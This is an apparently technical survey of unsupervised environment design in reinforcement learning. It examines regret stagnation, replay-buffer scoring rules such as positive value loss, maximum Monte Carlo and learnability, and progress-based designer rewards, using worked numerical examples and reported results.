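These experiments show that regret stagnation can happen and that excluding the levels that cause it helps. They provide less evidence about whether ReMiDi would be useful elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues built in the irreducible regret deliberately, and in the robot experiment the rewards for the guessing game were much larger than those for walking. ReMiDi also relied on exact knowledge of which levels could have produced an episode, which is often unavailable.

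The comparison lacks a student trained on random levels. In the maze experiment, about half of that student's levels would have been ordinary mazes, so including this student would have shown how much of ReMiDi's advantage came simply from no longer training on T-mazes.

### When the coin flip is the wrong lesson

ReMiDi keeps the coin flip that the student learned in the first round, which may be a poor policy for the T-mazes. If 90% of the T-mazes that the student will meet after training have the goal on the left, always going left gives an average return of 0.8, while the coin flip gives 0. Minimax regret does not depend on these frequencies, and the student cannot learn them from a designer that builds each maze equally often.

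*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes SAMPLR, an algorithm for this problem. In its test, the student reaches a room and has to eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The banana is the better choice on average, but the designer can change how often it is correct in training. Students trained on the designer's levels did well on those levels but badly under the real frequencies. SAMPLR corrects for this by redrawing parts of the student's experience to match the real frequencies, which it has to know in advance.

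SAMPLR would not fix regret stagnation because, as Beukman and colleagues point out, it assumes that the designer still builds every kind of level that occurs in reality. Once the designer builds only T-mazes, the agent gets no experience of ordinary mazes for SAMPLR to correct.

### How much this matters in practice

One could object that few real training environments contain levels like these. Beukman and colleagues concede that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because a single policy can often do well on every level, and partly because current methods use imperfect estimates of regret, which may not pick out the levels where true regret is highest. *No Regrets* found that the usual estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret.

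They reply that the problem will grow as regret estimates improve and as people apply environment design to more complex and open-ended tasks, where one policy is less likely to be best on every level. Regret estimates are starting to improve, since Mead and colleagues worked on better ones in 2026. The second condition is plausible but harder to judge, because hidden information creates the problem only when the regret it causes exceeds the regret on the levels that the student could still learn.

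In the standard maze, a student that guesses wrong usually takes extra steps but still earns some of the reward. If an ambiguous maze has a regret of 0.18, as in the earlier example, a maze that the student fails completely would still have several times more. Training would stagnate only after the student's regret on all the other mazes fell below 0.18. Stagnation would then limit how far the student could refine its performance, whereas in the lever game it prevented the student from learning a basic skill at all.

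The relative size of the rewards can therefore determine whether training stagnates. If T-mazes gave rewards of 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1, their irreducible regret would be 0.4, and the designer would start with the ordinary mazes. Anyone who combines tasks with different reward scales could cause or prevent stagnation without intending to.

### Later changes to the objective

In 2025, Monette and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ReMiDi, cited regret stagnation as a further reason for their doubts about regret. Their designer gets a bonus, with weight α, for spreading its choices across levels. Its best distribution gives each level a probability proportional to exp(regret/α), which keeps ordinary mazes in training but still favours T-mazes. With α at 0.1, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 is 37% as likely as a T-maze with a regret of 1.0. Once the student has reduced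 its regret on the ordinary maze to 0.5, that maze is less than 1% as likely as the T-maze.

Another approach is to stop training on a level after too many failures. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in sequences from easy to hard. In the first stage, the student abandons a sequence after practising one level a set number of times without reaching a target score. This would limit the time spent on T-mazes, although it would also discard levels that the student was learning slowly. The second stage favours levels where the student did better than its critic predicted, which could bring back T-mazes where the student guessed correctly by luck. Liu and Chen compared the method with random levels, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, but not with ReMiDi.

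*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a level solved with probability p. But a T-maze where the agent guesses which way to turn gets the highest possible score on that measure too, because the agent solves it half the time.

The same weakness could appear in the training of language models. *Frontier Learning* (2026) has a model attempt each problem several times and defines regret as 1 minus the success rate if at least one attempt succeeds, and as zero otherwise. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and leaves out the information needed to answer it. A model that guesses on eight attempts would average a regret of about 0.65, compared with about 0.50 for an answerable problem that it solves half the time. The unanswerable question would therefore get priority, and further training would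 not lower its regret.

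## Replay buffers that keep the levels a student fails to learn from

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL store scored levels in a buffer, which can fill up with levels the student learns nothing from. When the student does learn from a level, that level's score falls and it loses its place in the buffer. After many replays, the remaining levels are the ones that change the student least, although neither method measures how much a level changes the student.

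### Ten levels over five rounds

Suppose a buffer holds ten levels. Five are teaching levels that each start with a score of 0.9, and each replay halves that score because the student learns. The other five are stalling levels that each have a score of 0.8, which replay doesn't change. In each round, the student plays all ten levels once.

If no new levels arrive, each teaching level's score falls to about 0.03 after five rounds. A buffer that sampled in proportion to the scores would then draw a stalling level 97% of the time. The rank-based weights of prioritized level replay reduce this to 78%.

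Suppose the generator also produces two new levels after every round, one of each kind. A new level replaces the lowest-scoring level in the buffer if it scores higher.

| After round | Teaching levels | Stalling levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

Stalling levels fill nine of the buffer's ten places, although the generator produces stalling and teaching levels in equal numbers and the teaching levels start with higher scores. The tenth place always holds the newest teaching level, which drops out after one replay.

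A designer rewarded for regret over the whole run might settle on the same nine levels. But a buffer can reproduce only holding back, not steering. In the earlier three-level example, level C would score only 0.2, so the buffer would drop it almost at once. The later regret from the bad habit that C teaches would count towards the scores of other levels.

A student may be learning a hard maze slowly, in which case the maze should stay in the buffer even though its score remains high. The harm comes from keeping levels with irreducible regret and levels whose scores are wrong. How often scores are wrong depends on how the algorithm estimates regret.

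### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Both of the usual estimates rely on the student's critic. Let V(t) be the return that the critic predicts from step t onwards, r(t) the reward at that step and γ the discount factor. The critic's error at one step is

δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t)

Adding up the errors from step t to the end of the episode gives the *advantage*, a measure of how far the rest of the episode beat the prediction:

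A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. The two estimates are then

Positive value loss = average over all steps of max(A(t), 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo = average over all steps of [R_max − V(t)]

where R_max is the student's highest return on the level so far. Positive value loss counts only the steps from which things went better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo treats the student's best run as a stand-in for the best achievable return.

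When Jiang and colleagues adopted these scores in 2021, they warned that positive value loss is highly biased because it measures results against the current policy, which may be far from the best one. Maximum Monte Carlo removes some of that bias, but each score can stay high on a level from which the student can learn nothing more.

Noisy returns are one reason a buffer keeps levels that the student fails to learn from. For example, a level might give a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the student does. True regret is then zero, and a perfectly accurate critic predicts 0.5. However much the student practises, positive value loss still averages 0.25 if the episode is a single step (0.5 after a win and 0 after a loss), and maximum Monte Carlo stays at 0.5 from the first win onwards.

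A lucky run has a lasting effect on the maximum Monte Carlo score, because R_max can only rise. Suppose that luck spreads the returns on a level evenly between 0 and 1. The best of two runs averages 0.67 and the best of ten averages 0.91, while the critic's prediction stays at 0.5. The average score therefore rises from 0.17 after two runs to 0.41 after ten, so replaying the level tends to raise its priority for further replay. Under positive value loss, a lucky run inflates the score only until the next replay.

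A poor critic may matter most. Suppose success earns a reward of 0.9 and failure earns 0, and the critic predicts 0.6 on every level because the student sees too little to tell levels apart. If we again treat the episode as one step, positive value loss averages p × 0.3 on a level the student solves with probability p, so it is highest on levels the student always solves. Maximum Monte Carlo is 0.3 on every level the student has solved at least once.

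With an accurate critic, the same formulas give 0.9 × p(1 − p) for positive value loss, which is proportional to learnability, and 0.9 × (1 − p) for maximum Monte Carlo, which is the true regret. What these scores measure therefore depends heavily on the critic's accuracy.

### What the buffers contained

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using a laser range finder. They ran their best student from prioritized level replay on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then had the student play these levels again for 512 time steps in ten parallel copies and averaged the scores.

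Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the student had already mastered ranked alongside those it could solve only sometimes. On solvable levels, a higher success rate means lower regret, so a score that rises with success ranks levels in roughly the wrong order. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem, because the robot sees little of its surroundings. That fits the calculation for a critic that cannot distinguish between levels.

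This measurement used one student in one environment. A second measurement tracked the buffers throughout training, with three seeds. The maximum possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Prioritized level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
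| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The buffers had no higher a proportion of learnable levels than random sampling, though the comparison is rough because the last row comes from a different student. Taking only the 50 highest-scoring levels in each buffer didn't raise the proportion.

These buffers mostly kept levels that the student could already solve, and its true regret on most of those levels was close to zero. The buffers selected high-scoring levels, as they should, but the critic was wrong about most of the levels they kept. A designer that profited from a weak student would instead have kept levels on which the student fails.

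Levels in the prioritized level replay buffer had a mean success rate of about 0.85, and almost none had intermediate rates, which implies that the student almost never solved roughly one level in seven. Some of these were probably impossible, since a considerably larger share of the levels that Rutherford and colleagues selected by learnability were solvable.

To test regret separately from its estimates, the researchers also scored levels by 1 minus the student's success rate and sampled only solvable ones, which comes close to true regret. In the single-robot task, students trained this way did about as well as those trained by selecting for learnability, and no other method matched these two on both the random and the hand-made test levels. Training on high regret therefore worked in that task. But the same score did badly when impossible levels were included, because it ranked them highest.

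Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability in prioritized level replay and ACCEL also improved the students they trained. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites these findings to justify using learnability, but still chooses replays by the usual mix of rank and staleness.

### What stops a buffer from filling up

Staleness sampling guarantees some practice on every stored level, whatever its score. In the example without new levels, setting the staleness weight ρ to 0.3 cuts the stalling levels' share of replays from 78% to about 70%, or lower once the teaching levels have gone longer without being replayed.

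In the original experiments of Jiang and colleagues on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, replay improved results only when the sampling rule used both score and staleness. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) adds that sampling by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than drawing levels at random. It attributes the benefit of staleness to keeping scores up to date as the student changes. Score-only sampling would also do poorly if the buffer filled with levels the student fails to learn from, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

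Rescoring after each replay corrects errors that vary from one play to the next, but it can't correct a critic that makes the same mistake every time, and it doesn't change R_max. Rescoring is also slow. Mead and colleagues used buffers of 8,000 levels and 256 parallel environments, so refreshing every score takes at least 32 batches of replays, and more if high-scoring levels are replayed repeatedly.

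Rescoring also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. The buffer soon replays and rescores a level whose score is too high, but it may drop one whose score is too low before the student plays it again.

New levels help if the generator supplies enough of them and they can outscore the stalling levels already in the buffer. If the generator in the example offered five levels of each kind per round instead of one, the buffer would stay half teaching and half stalling. But if stalling levels scored 0.95 instead of 0.8, they would fill all ten places within five rounds, even with only one new level of each kind per round, and new teaching levels with a score of 0.9 could no longer get in.

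In the pseudocode published by Jiang and colleagues, a new level replaces the level with the lowest probability of replay if the new level has a higher score. Staleness raises that probability, so a low-scoring level is most likely to be removed just after the student has played it. As a side effect, the buffer can lose a level right after the student has learned from it, and if the student later forgets what it learned, the buffer no longer has the level that would reveal this.

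ACCEL's edits could either reduce or increase the share of levels in the buffer that the student fails to learn from. Removing one wall may make a hopeless maze useful for training. But ACCEL edits the levels it replays, so a level that it keeps replaying while the student makes no progress also produces the most copies. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* assumes that regret varies smoothly between neighbouring levels. If errors in the score do too, copies of a level with an inflated score will also have inflated scores. The buffer measurements are consistent with this, since ACCEL's buffers contained an even larger share of mastered levels than those of prioritized level replay. However, ACCEL's edits also start from levels that the student has a good chance of solving, which could explain the difference even if errors are not copied.

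### Why the robust version trains only on replayed levels

Jiang and colleagues analysed the original form of prioritized level replay, which also trains on new random levels, as a game with two designers, one that picks levels for regret and one that picks at random. Let q be the share of training episodes that the regret-based designer supplies. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium of this game,

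student's worst regret ≤ lowest possible worst regret + 2 × (range of returns) × (1 − q)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the mixture is even, the last term is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. If the student trains only on levels picked for regret, the term vanishes and the student has a minimax regret policy, which is why unscored levels are left out of training.

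Their counterexample shows how random levels can break the guarantee. One version, with returns between 0 and 1, has two special levels and many ordinary ones. Each special level has a specialist policy that scores 1 on that level and 0 on all others. Each also has a generalist policy that scores slightly over 0.5 on that level, 0 on the other special level, and slightly over 0.25 on every ordinary level.

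Mixing the two specialists equally gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But when half of all episodes are random, a specialist's average return is 0.25 and a generalist's is slightly higher. A student that maximizes its average return will therefore choose the generalists, and mixing those two equally leaves a regret of nearly 0.75 on each special level. The regret-based designer keeps presenting the special levels, but the generalists gain more on the random levels than they lose on the special ones.

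Removing the random levels from training also helped in practice. In mazes with up to 25 wall blocks, the original version averaged a return of 0.5 on eight test mazes after 250 million steps, and the robust version averaged 0.6. The robust version averaged 0.7 when it ran for twice as long, which gave it as many updates as the original.

The proof does not cover a buffer like those in *No Regrets*. It assumes that the curator maximizes true regret over all possible levels, but a real buffer ranks only the levels its generator produced, using regret estimates that can be badly wrong. Jiang and colleagues also state that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even if the proof's guarantee held, it would not keep levels with irreducible regret out of the buffer.

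The change also makes a bad buffer more harmful, because under the robust scheme the student trains only on levels from the buffer. Under the original scheme with an even mixture, half of the student's training would still come from fresh levels even if every stored level were useless. The better maze and car-racing results suggest that the change was worth this risk in those environments.

Another way to recover the guarantee is to replace the random generator with one that is also trained to maximize regret. Jiang and colleagues did this by combining PAIRED's designer with replay, and gave the student and the antagonist separate buffers. On the same test mazes, the combination averaged 0.4, compared with 0.2 for plain PAIRED, but it scored lower than both versions of prioritized level replay.

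### Maximised Negative Advantage

According to Mead and colleagues, both older estimates miss the hardest levels a student could learn from. Positive value loss gives high scores to levels where episodes go better than predicted, but episodes on hard levels tend to go worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good run to score a level highly, and good runs are rare on hard levels. Both estimates usefully give low scores to impossible levels, but the same tendency favours levels with high success rates.

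Their replacement, *Maximised Negative Advantage*, measures how far an episode fell short of its best prospects. For step t and a horizon of n steps, it uses two quantities:

Best(t, n) = the highest of V(t), r(t) + γ V(t+1), … , up to n steps ahead

Gap(t, n) = Best(t, n) − [ rewards over the n steps + γⁿ V(t+n) ]

Suppose the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as the student approaches the goal, and the student then takes a wrong turn and runs out of time. Ignoring the discount, the gap over the whole episode is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The reasoning is that if the critic is right and the environment is deterministic, a better policy could reach the same point and collect at least 0.8 on average from there.

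The final score averages these gaps over all steps and a range of horizons, giving longer horizons less weight. A critic that overestimates returns could still produce large gaps on an impossible level, so any level the student has never solved gets a score of zero.

The earlier example, in which a critic predicts 0.6 everywhere and the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, shows how this should affect a buffer. The table treats each episode as one step and omits the weighting of horizons.

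| Student's success rate | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | Maximised Negative Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved, but solvable | 0.90 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under positive value loss, the mastered level gets the highest priority for a place in the buffer and the level solved one time in ten gets almost none. Maximised Negative Advantage reverses this order. However, it still gives a solvable level a score of zero until the student first solves it, so some of the hardest levels will drop out before the student has had much chance to solve them.

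The new score doesn't filter out noisy levels or levels with irreducible regret. On the level that pays 1 or 0 at random, an accurate critic's prediction is 0.5 too high half the time and 0.5 too low the other half, so the average shortfall is 0.25, the same as the average surplus under positive value loss. T-mazes, which have irreducible regret, would also stay in the buffer.

Mead and colleagues did not measure what their buffers contained, so the evidence that different levels survive is indirect. It comes from success rates on hand-made test levels, averaged over eight runs. The experiments used ordinary mazes, mazes with a locked door that the student must open with a key, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to storage places.

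| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Prioritized level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Prioritized level replay, Maximised Negative Advantage | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
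| ACCEL, Maximised Negative Advantage | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Dynamic generation, Maximised Negative Advantage | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The key mazes give the clearest sign that a buffer can do harm. With positive value loss as the score, prioritized level replay reached 3%, while students trained on random levels reached 52%. Few random mazes require the key, because the student can usually walk around the door. A buffer that undervalues levels the student struggles with would discard many of those few. Changing only the score raised the result from 3% to 84%, probably because the student was practising on different levels.

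The ranking reversed in Sokoban, where ACCEL reached 51% with maximum Monte Carlo and only 21% with the new score. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and most of the rest are hard, so there is less need for a score that favors difficult levels. If they are right, preferring levels that the student can already solve helps in Sokoban, though it can hurt in other environments.

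### Levels built during play

In *dynamic generation*, the last row of the table, Mead and colleagues' trained designer builds each level as the student explores it. The score is an average over the student's steps, so the designer can receive each step's share during play.

Dynamic generation's advantage over replay grew with maze size. On 17 by 17 key mazes, dynamic generation (78%) and prioritized level replay with the new score (77%) were about equal. On 21 by 21 mazes, dynamic generation reached 80%, while prioritized level replay fell to 43% and ACCEL to 31%. Training with dynamic generation took about four times as long as with the replay methods, so the extra time may not be worthwhile for small mazes.

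The choice of score mattered even more here than in a buffer. When Mead and colleagues trained the dynamic designer on positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo, its students did no better than those trained on random levels, and generally did worse. A buffer can only choose among existing levels, which limits how far it can exploit a faulty score, whereas a trained designer can build levels that exploit the fault. Under positive value loss, the designer gets more reward for levels that the critic predicts will be hard but that turn out to be easy, where the student needs no further practice.

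## Paying the designer for the student's progress

A designer rewarded for regret gets more reward from a weak student than from a strong one, even when the regret estimate is perfect. Rewarding the designer for the student's improvement instead may fix this, depending on how the method measures improvement. With some measures, the designer could keep its reward high while the student gets no better overall.

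### Learnability peaks at half success

The simplest candidate is learnability, p(1 − p) for a level that the student solves with probability p. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero if the student always or never succeeds. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues justify it as a rough estimate of expected improvement. If the only reward comes at the goal, p is the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the most its success rate can still rise. They also cite a result that, in two simple learning settings, the level with the highest learnability is the one with the greatest expected improvement at the next training step.

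The learnability formula uses only the student's current success rate. A student that succeeds 50% of the time and is about to master a level has the same learnability as one that has been stuck at 50% for a thousand rounds.

If a student's success rate on one level rises from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, a designer rewarded with learnability receives a total of 1.65 over those nine rounds. It would have received 2.25 if the student had stayed at 50% throughout, and the difference grows with every further round. A designer maximizing its return over the whole of training therefore still has an incentive to hold the student back. Regret is highest for a student that fails everything, whereas learnability is zero for such a student, so a designer rewarded with learnability gains by teaching the student up to 50% success and loses by teaching it further. As with regret, the incentive disappears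 if the designer can always find a new level at 50% success.

Levels that a student can only guess at are a separate problem, because a designer would choose them even without a long-run motive. A T-maze scores the maximum of 0.25 for as long as the student guesses left or right with equal probability. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic levels that end in success or failure. This excludes levels with random payoffs, but not T-mazes, where the layout is fixed and the randomness comes from the student's guess. For tasks without a clear success or failure, they suggest using the variance of the rewards from repeated play, which would also favour levels with random payoffs.

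The problem shrinks as the number of options grows. In the lever game, a student guessing among 64 hidden levers succeeds once in 64 attempts, so the learnability is only 0.015. An untrained student would start with the same score on levels where the answer is visible, but that score would rise as soon as the student began to learn. Under regret, levels with a hidden answer always scored about ten times as much as any level with a visible one. Learnability would therefore have avoided the most extreme example of regret stagnation, but it does not solve the problem in T-mazes.

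### Results of sampling by learnability

Sampling for Learnability, the method in *No Regrets*, has no trained designer. With the default settings, the student first plays 5,000 random levels, and the algorithm stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The student then trains for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half from the store and half newly generated. The algorithm then discards the store and builds a new one.

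Rebuilding the store prevents levels from keeping their place because of outdated scores. A T-maze could still qualify whenever the generator produced one, but the random half of each batch guarantees the student some practice on other levels.

Rutherford and colleagues tested how well each student performed on its own worst levels. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels and had the student play each one ten times. They then picked the levels with the lowest success rates and had the student play these again, so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it.

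- With a single robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates averaged over every level, but Sampling for Learnability did better than the usual replay methods on the worst ones.
- With four robots, it outperformed all the replay methods, none of which had beaten random levels.
- In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-made tests, and Sampling for Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst random levels.
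- In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the task also change between levels, it beat prioritized level replay and random levels given the same computing time as prioritized level replay.

The method needs many extra episodes to measure success rates. These take little time in the fast simulators that Rutherford and colleagues used, and in two of the four domains they gave the method fewer training updates to compensate. In a slow simulator, the extra episodes could take too long to be practical.

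These results support using learnability to rank random levels, but they don't show what a designer would build if learnability were its reward. A random generator produces a T-maze only by chance, whereas a trained designer could learn to build one every time.

### Progress on a fixed set of levels

A more direct approach is to measure the student before and after training and reward the designer for the change. Let P(t) be the student's total success rate over a fixed set of test levels after t rounds. If the designer's reward for each round is P(t+1) − P(t), then over T rounds it receives

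[P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(T) − P(T−1)] = P(T) − P(0)

The designer's total reward is the student's final performance minus its initial performance, because everything in between cancels. If the student learns something, forgets it and learns it again, the designer loses as much when the student forgets as it gains when the student relearns. The designer also gains nothing by making the student worse at the start, because any decline it causes counts against it. A designer that looks further ahead therefore has more reason to produce a good final student, whereas under regret it has more reason to hold the student back.

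Discounting changes this only slightly. With a discount factor β below 1, a gain followed by an equal loss leaves a small profit, since the gain comes first. But keeping the gain is worth more. In an endless run, the designer's total works out as

(1 − β) × [P(1) + β P(2) + β² P(3) + …] − P(0)

which is a weighted average of the student's later performance minus its starting performance. If β is 0.9 and a student starts at 0.2, alternating between 0.8 and 0.2 gives the designer about 0.32, while staying at 0.8 gives it 0.6.

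Gains and losses cancel only if the designer's reward can be negative. Some versions of PAIRED replace negative regret with zero, and a similar rule here would reward the designer for gains without penalizing it for losses. The designer could then receive a reward of 0.6 every second round if the student's score alternated between 0.2 and 0.8. The test levels also have to stay the same and represent what the student should learn, because the designer has no incentive to preserve skills that they don't measure.

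Li and colleagues, whose designer receives a representation of the student's policy, use this sum as the main part of its reward. They were concerned that a designer could raise the total by improving some skills at the expense of others, so they subtract a fairness penalty:

Reward = Σ (change on each test level) − η × (standard deviation of the changes) / |average change|

The constant η sets the weight of the penalty. If the student's success rises by 0.3 on one test level and 0.1 on another, the fraction is about 0.7. If it rises by 0.3 on one and falls by 0.2 on the other, the fraction is about 7. The designer therefore receives a much larger penalty when the student improves on one level but gets worse on another.

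Unlike the first term, the penalty doesn't cancel over a training run. Once the student stops improving, the formula as published can give the designer a higher reward when the student gets evenly worse than when it stays roughly the same. For example, if success changes by +0.02 on one level and −0.01 on the other, which could easily be noise, the fraction is about 4.2, and with η at 0.1 the designer's reward is about −0.41. If success falls by 0.1 on both levels, the fraction is zero and the reward is −0.20. An implementation could avoid this by capping the penalty.

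### Progress on the level just trained

Measuring the student on a whole test set after every round takes a lot of compute. Measuring progress only on the level it has just practised takes less, but leaves out any decline in performance on other levels.

Suppose that training on level A raises the student's success on A from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers its success on B from 0.8 to 0.2, and that training on B does the reverse.

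| Round | Level trained | Success on A | Success on B | Average success | Progress on the trained level | Progress on both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | | |
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for progress on the trained level gets 0.6 in every round, although the student's average stays at 0.5. The designer switches levels even without a long-run objective, because after a round on A, more practice on A brings no progress and practice on B brings 0.6. If there were also a level D on which the student could improve by 0.4 without forgetting anything, this designer would never choose it.

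A designer with a long-run objective would go further and prefer levels that cause forgetting. A gentler version of A might raise success on A without affecting B. Both versions would give a reward of 0.6 in the first round, so a designer that maximizes only its immediate one-level reward would have no preference between them. But the gentler version would leave the student at 0.8 on both levels, with no more progress to make, so the designer would receive a total of 0.6 over ten rounds. It would receive 6.0 from a student that keeps forgetting. The more the designer values later rewards, the more it gains from choosing levels that damage other skills, which is a form of steering.

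In a T-maze, a student that turns left with probability 0.2 succeeds on 20% of left-hand mazes and 80% of right-hand ones, and practice on left-hand mazes can reverse the two figures. Under exact regret, the designer gains almost nothing by pushing the student back and forth, because regret over a full cycle averages the same as for a student that turns at random. Rewarding progress on the trained level gives the designer a reason to steer the student this way, because the cycle gives a reward of 0.6 a round, while a student that keeps turning at random gives none.

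The size of the problem depends on how much the student forgets. Training on many levels in the same batch should reduce forgetting, since A and B then contribute to the same weight updates.

### Marginal benefit

Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a designer on this kind of reward. They objected to regret because it measures the most a student could gain from a level. In LunarLander, a simulated rocket-landing task, they compared regret with the change in the student's performance after 10,000 steps of training. The two were positively correlated, but the results varied so much that high regret was often followed by little improvement.

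Their method keeps two copies of the student, called Alice and Bob, which start each round with the same weights. The designer builds a level, Bob plays it, and Alice trains on it. Alice then plays it again, and the designer's reward is

Marginal benefit = (Alice's return on the level) − (Bob's return on the level)

Finally, Bob copies Alice's weights. The designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because Alice and Bob score the same on it. The method needs neither PAIRED's antagonist nor an estimate of the best achievable score.

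Li and colleagues describe marginal benefit in their introduction as improvement on validation environments, but their definition and pseudocode compute it on the generated level itself. The designer could therefore gain reward by alternating between two levels when training on each undoes the student's progress on the other. The reward is also a difference between two noisy scores, so an improvement has to be fairly large to be distinguishable from noise.

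The order of the steps changes what the designer is rewarded for. An earlier version, *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023), compared Alice and Bob before Alice trained on the new level, so the difference between them came from Alice's previous update. In the example above, a designer that had just used A would have received +0.6 for building A again and −0.6 for building B. That reward favours levels close to the last one, even if the student has nothing left to learn from them. In the 2025 version, the designer gets credit for the level that caused the improvement.

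Li and colleagues measured how varied the stored levels were, and the version guided only by marginal benefit had the least varied store of all the methods they compared. They attribute this to the tendency of trained designers to keep producing similar levels. The store would be narrow if the designer had found a pair of levels that earned it high reward, but also if it had stopped exploring, as PAIRED's designer did in mazes. The measurement can't separate these explanations because it doesn't record the order of the levels or what the student forgot. Adding a preference for diverse levels raised the variety to that of random generation.

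With five seeds per method, the version with the diversity term outperformed PAIRED, random levels, and PAIRED combined with replay on unfamiliar mazes. Both versions also did better on average than the other methods on Formula One tracks and on most of the terrains for a two-legged walking robot. In LunarLander, marginal benefit predicted improvement on other levels better than regret did, which suggests that gains there usually carried over. The students should have transferred badly if the designer had been cycling between incompatible levels. Li and colleagues left out prioritized level replay and ACCEL, saying that those methods' results vary widely between runs, so the experiments don't show whether a trained designer with this reward beats a ranking rule.

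### Parameter change

Measuring marginal benefit requires extra episodes to evaluate the student after training. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids these episodes by measuring how far training on a level moves the student's weights.

The argument starts from a single training step. Let J(w) be the student's expected return on a level with weights w. An ideal step moves the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest, with step size α:

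w′ = w + α ∇J(w)

For a small step, the improvement is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

J(w′) − J(w) ≈ ∇J(w) · (w′ − w)

The first equation gives ∇J(w) = (w′ − w)/α. Substituting this into the second gives

J(w′) − J(w) ≈ ‖w′ − w‖² / α

where ‖w′ − w‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. PACE uses the right-hand side as the level's score. Yuan and colleagues are clear that the derivation is idealized and serves as motivation. The actual student takes several steps on each batch of data, with limits on how far it can move.

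A very simple student shows how this score relates to learnability. Suppose that it has one weight and solves a level with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient is p(1 − p), so a step changes the weight by α p(1 − p) and the score is

α × [p(1 − p)]²

For this student, PACE ranks levels in the same order as learnability but gives more weight to levels the student solves half the time. Its score is almost eight times as high at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.9, while learnability is less than three times as high. In a large network the two rankings can differ, because different levels depend on different weights.

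Even with a perfect approximation, the score would measure progress only on the level just trained. Levels A and B would both keep high scores as the student went back and forth between them.

The score also can't be negative. This doesn't matter in the derivation, because a step along the exact gradient always improves performance on the level. But a real update is estimated from a limited number of episodes, so it is partly noise, and squaring it turns that noise into a positive score too.

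For example, a student might choose between two actions equally often while its critic predicts a return of 0.5. On a learnable level, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and a single episode moves the student's weight by 0.25α towards the better action, whichever one it tries. On a noisy level, the payoff is 1 or 0 at random, and an episode moves the weight by 0.25α in a random direction. Both levels score 0.0625α, although the student can learn only from the learnable one. Averaging over n episodes divides the noisy level's expected score by n and leaves the learnable level's score unchanged. Under the settings listed for the maze experiments, the student collects 256 steps at a time and an episode can last 250, so a level that the student fails may provide little more than one episode to average over.

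Several features of PACE limit the damage:

- The generator is random, so no part of the system learns to build levels that shake the student's weights.
- The update used for scoring is provisional. The algorithm computes it, measures it and discards it, and in the mazes the student trains only on levels replayed from the store.
- The student's training method, PPO, restricts how much one batch of data can change its behaviour, and the settings also cap the size of the gradient.
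- Replay depends on the rank of the scores, so a level with an enormous score has no advantage over one that is just ahead of the next.
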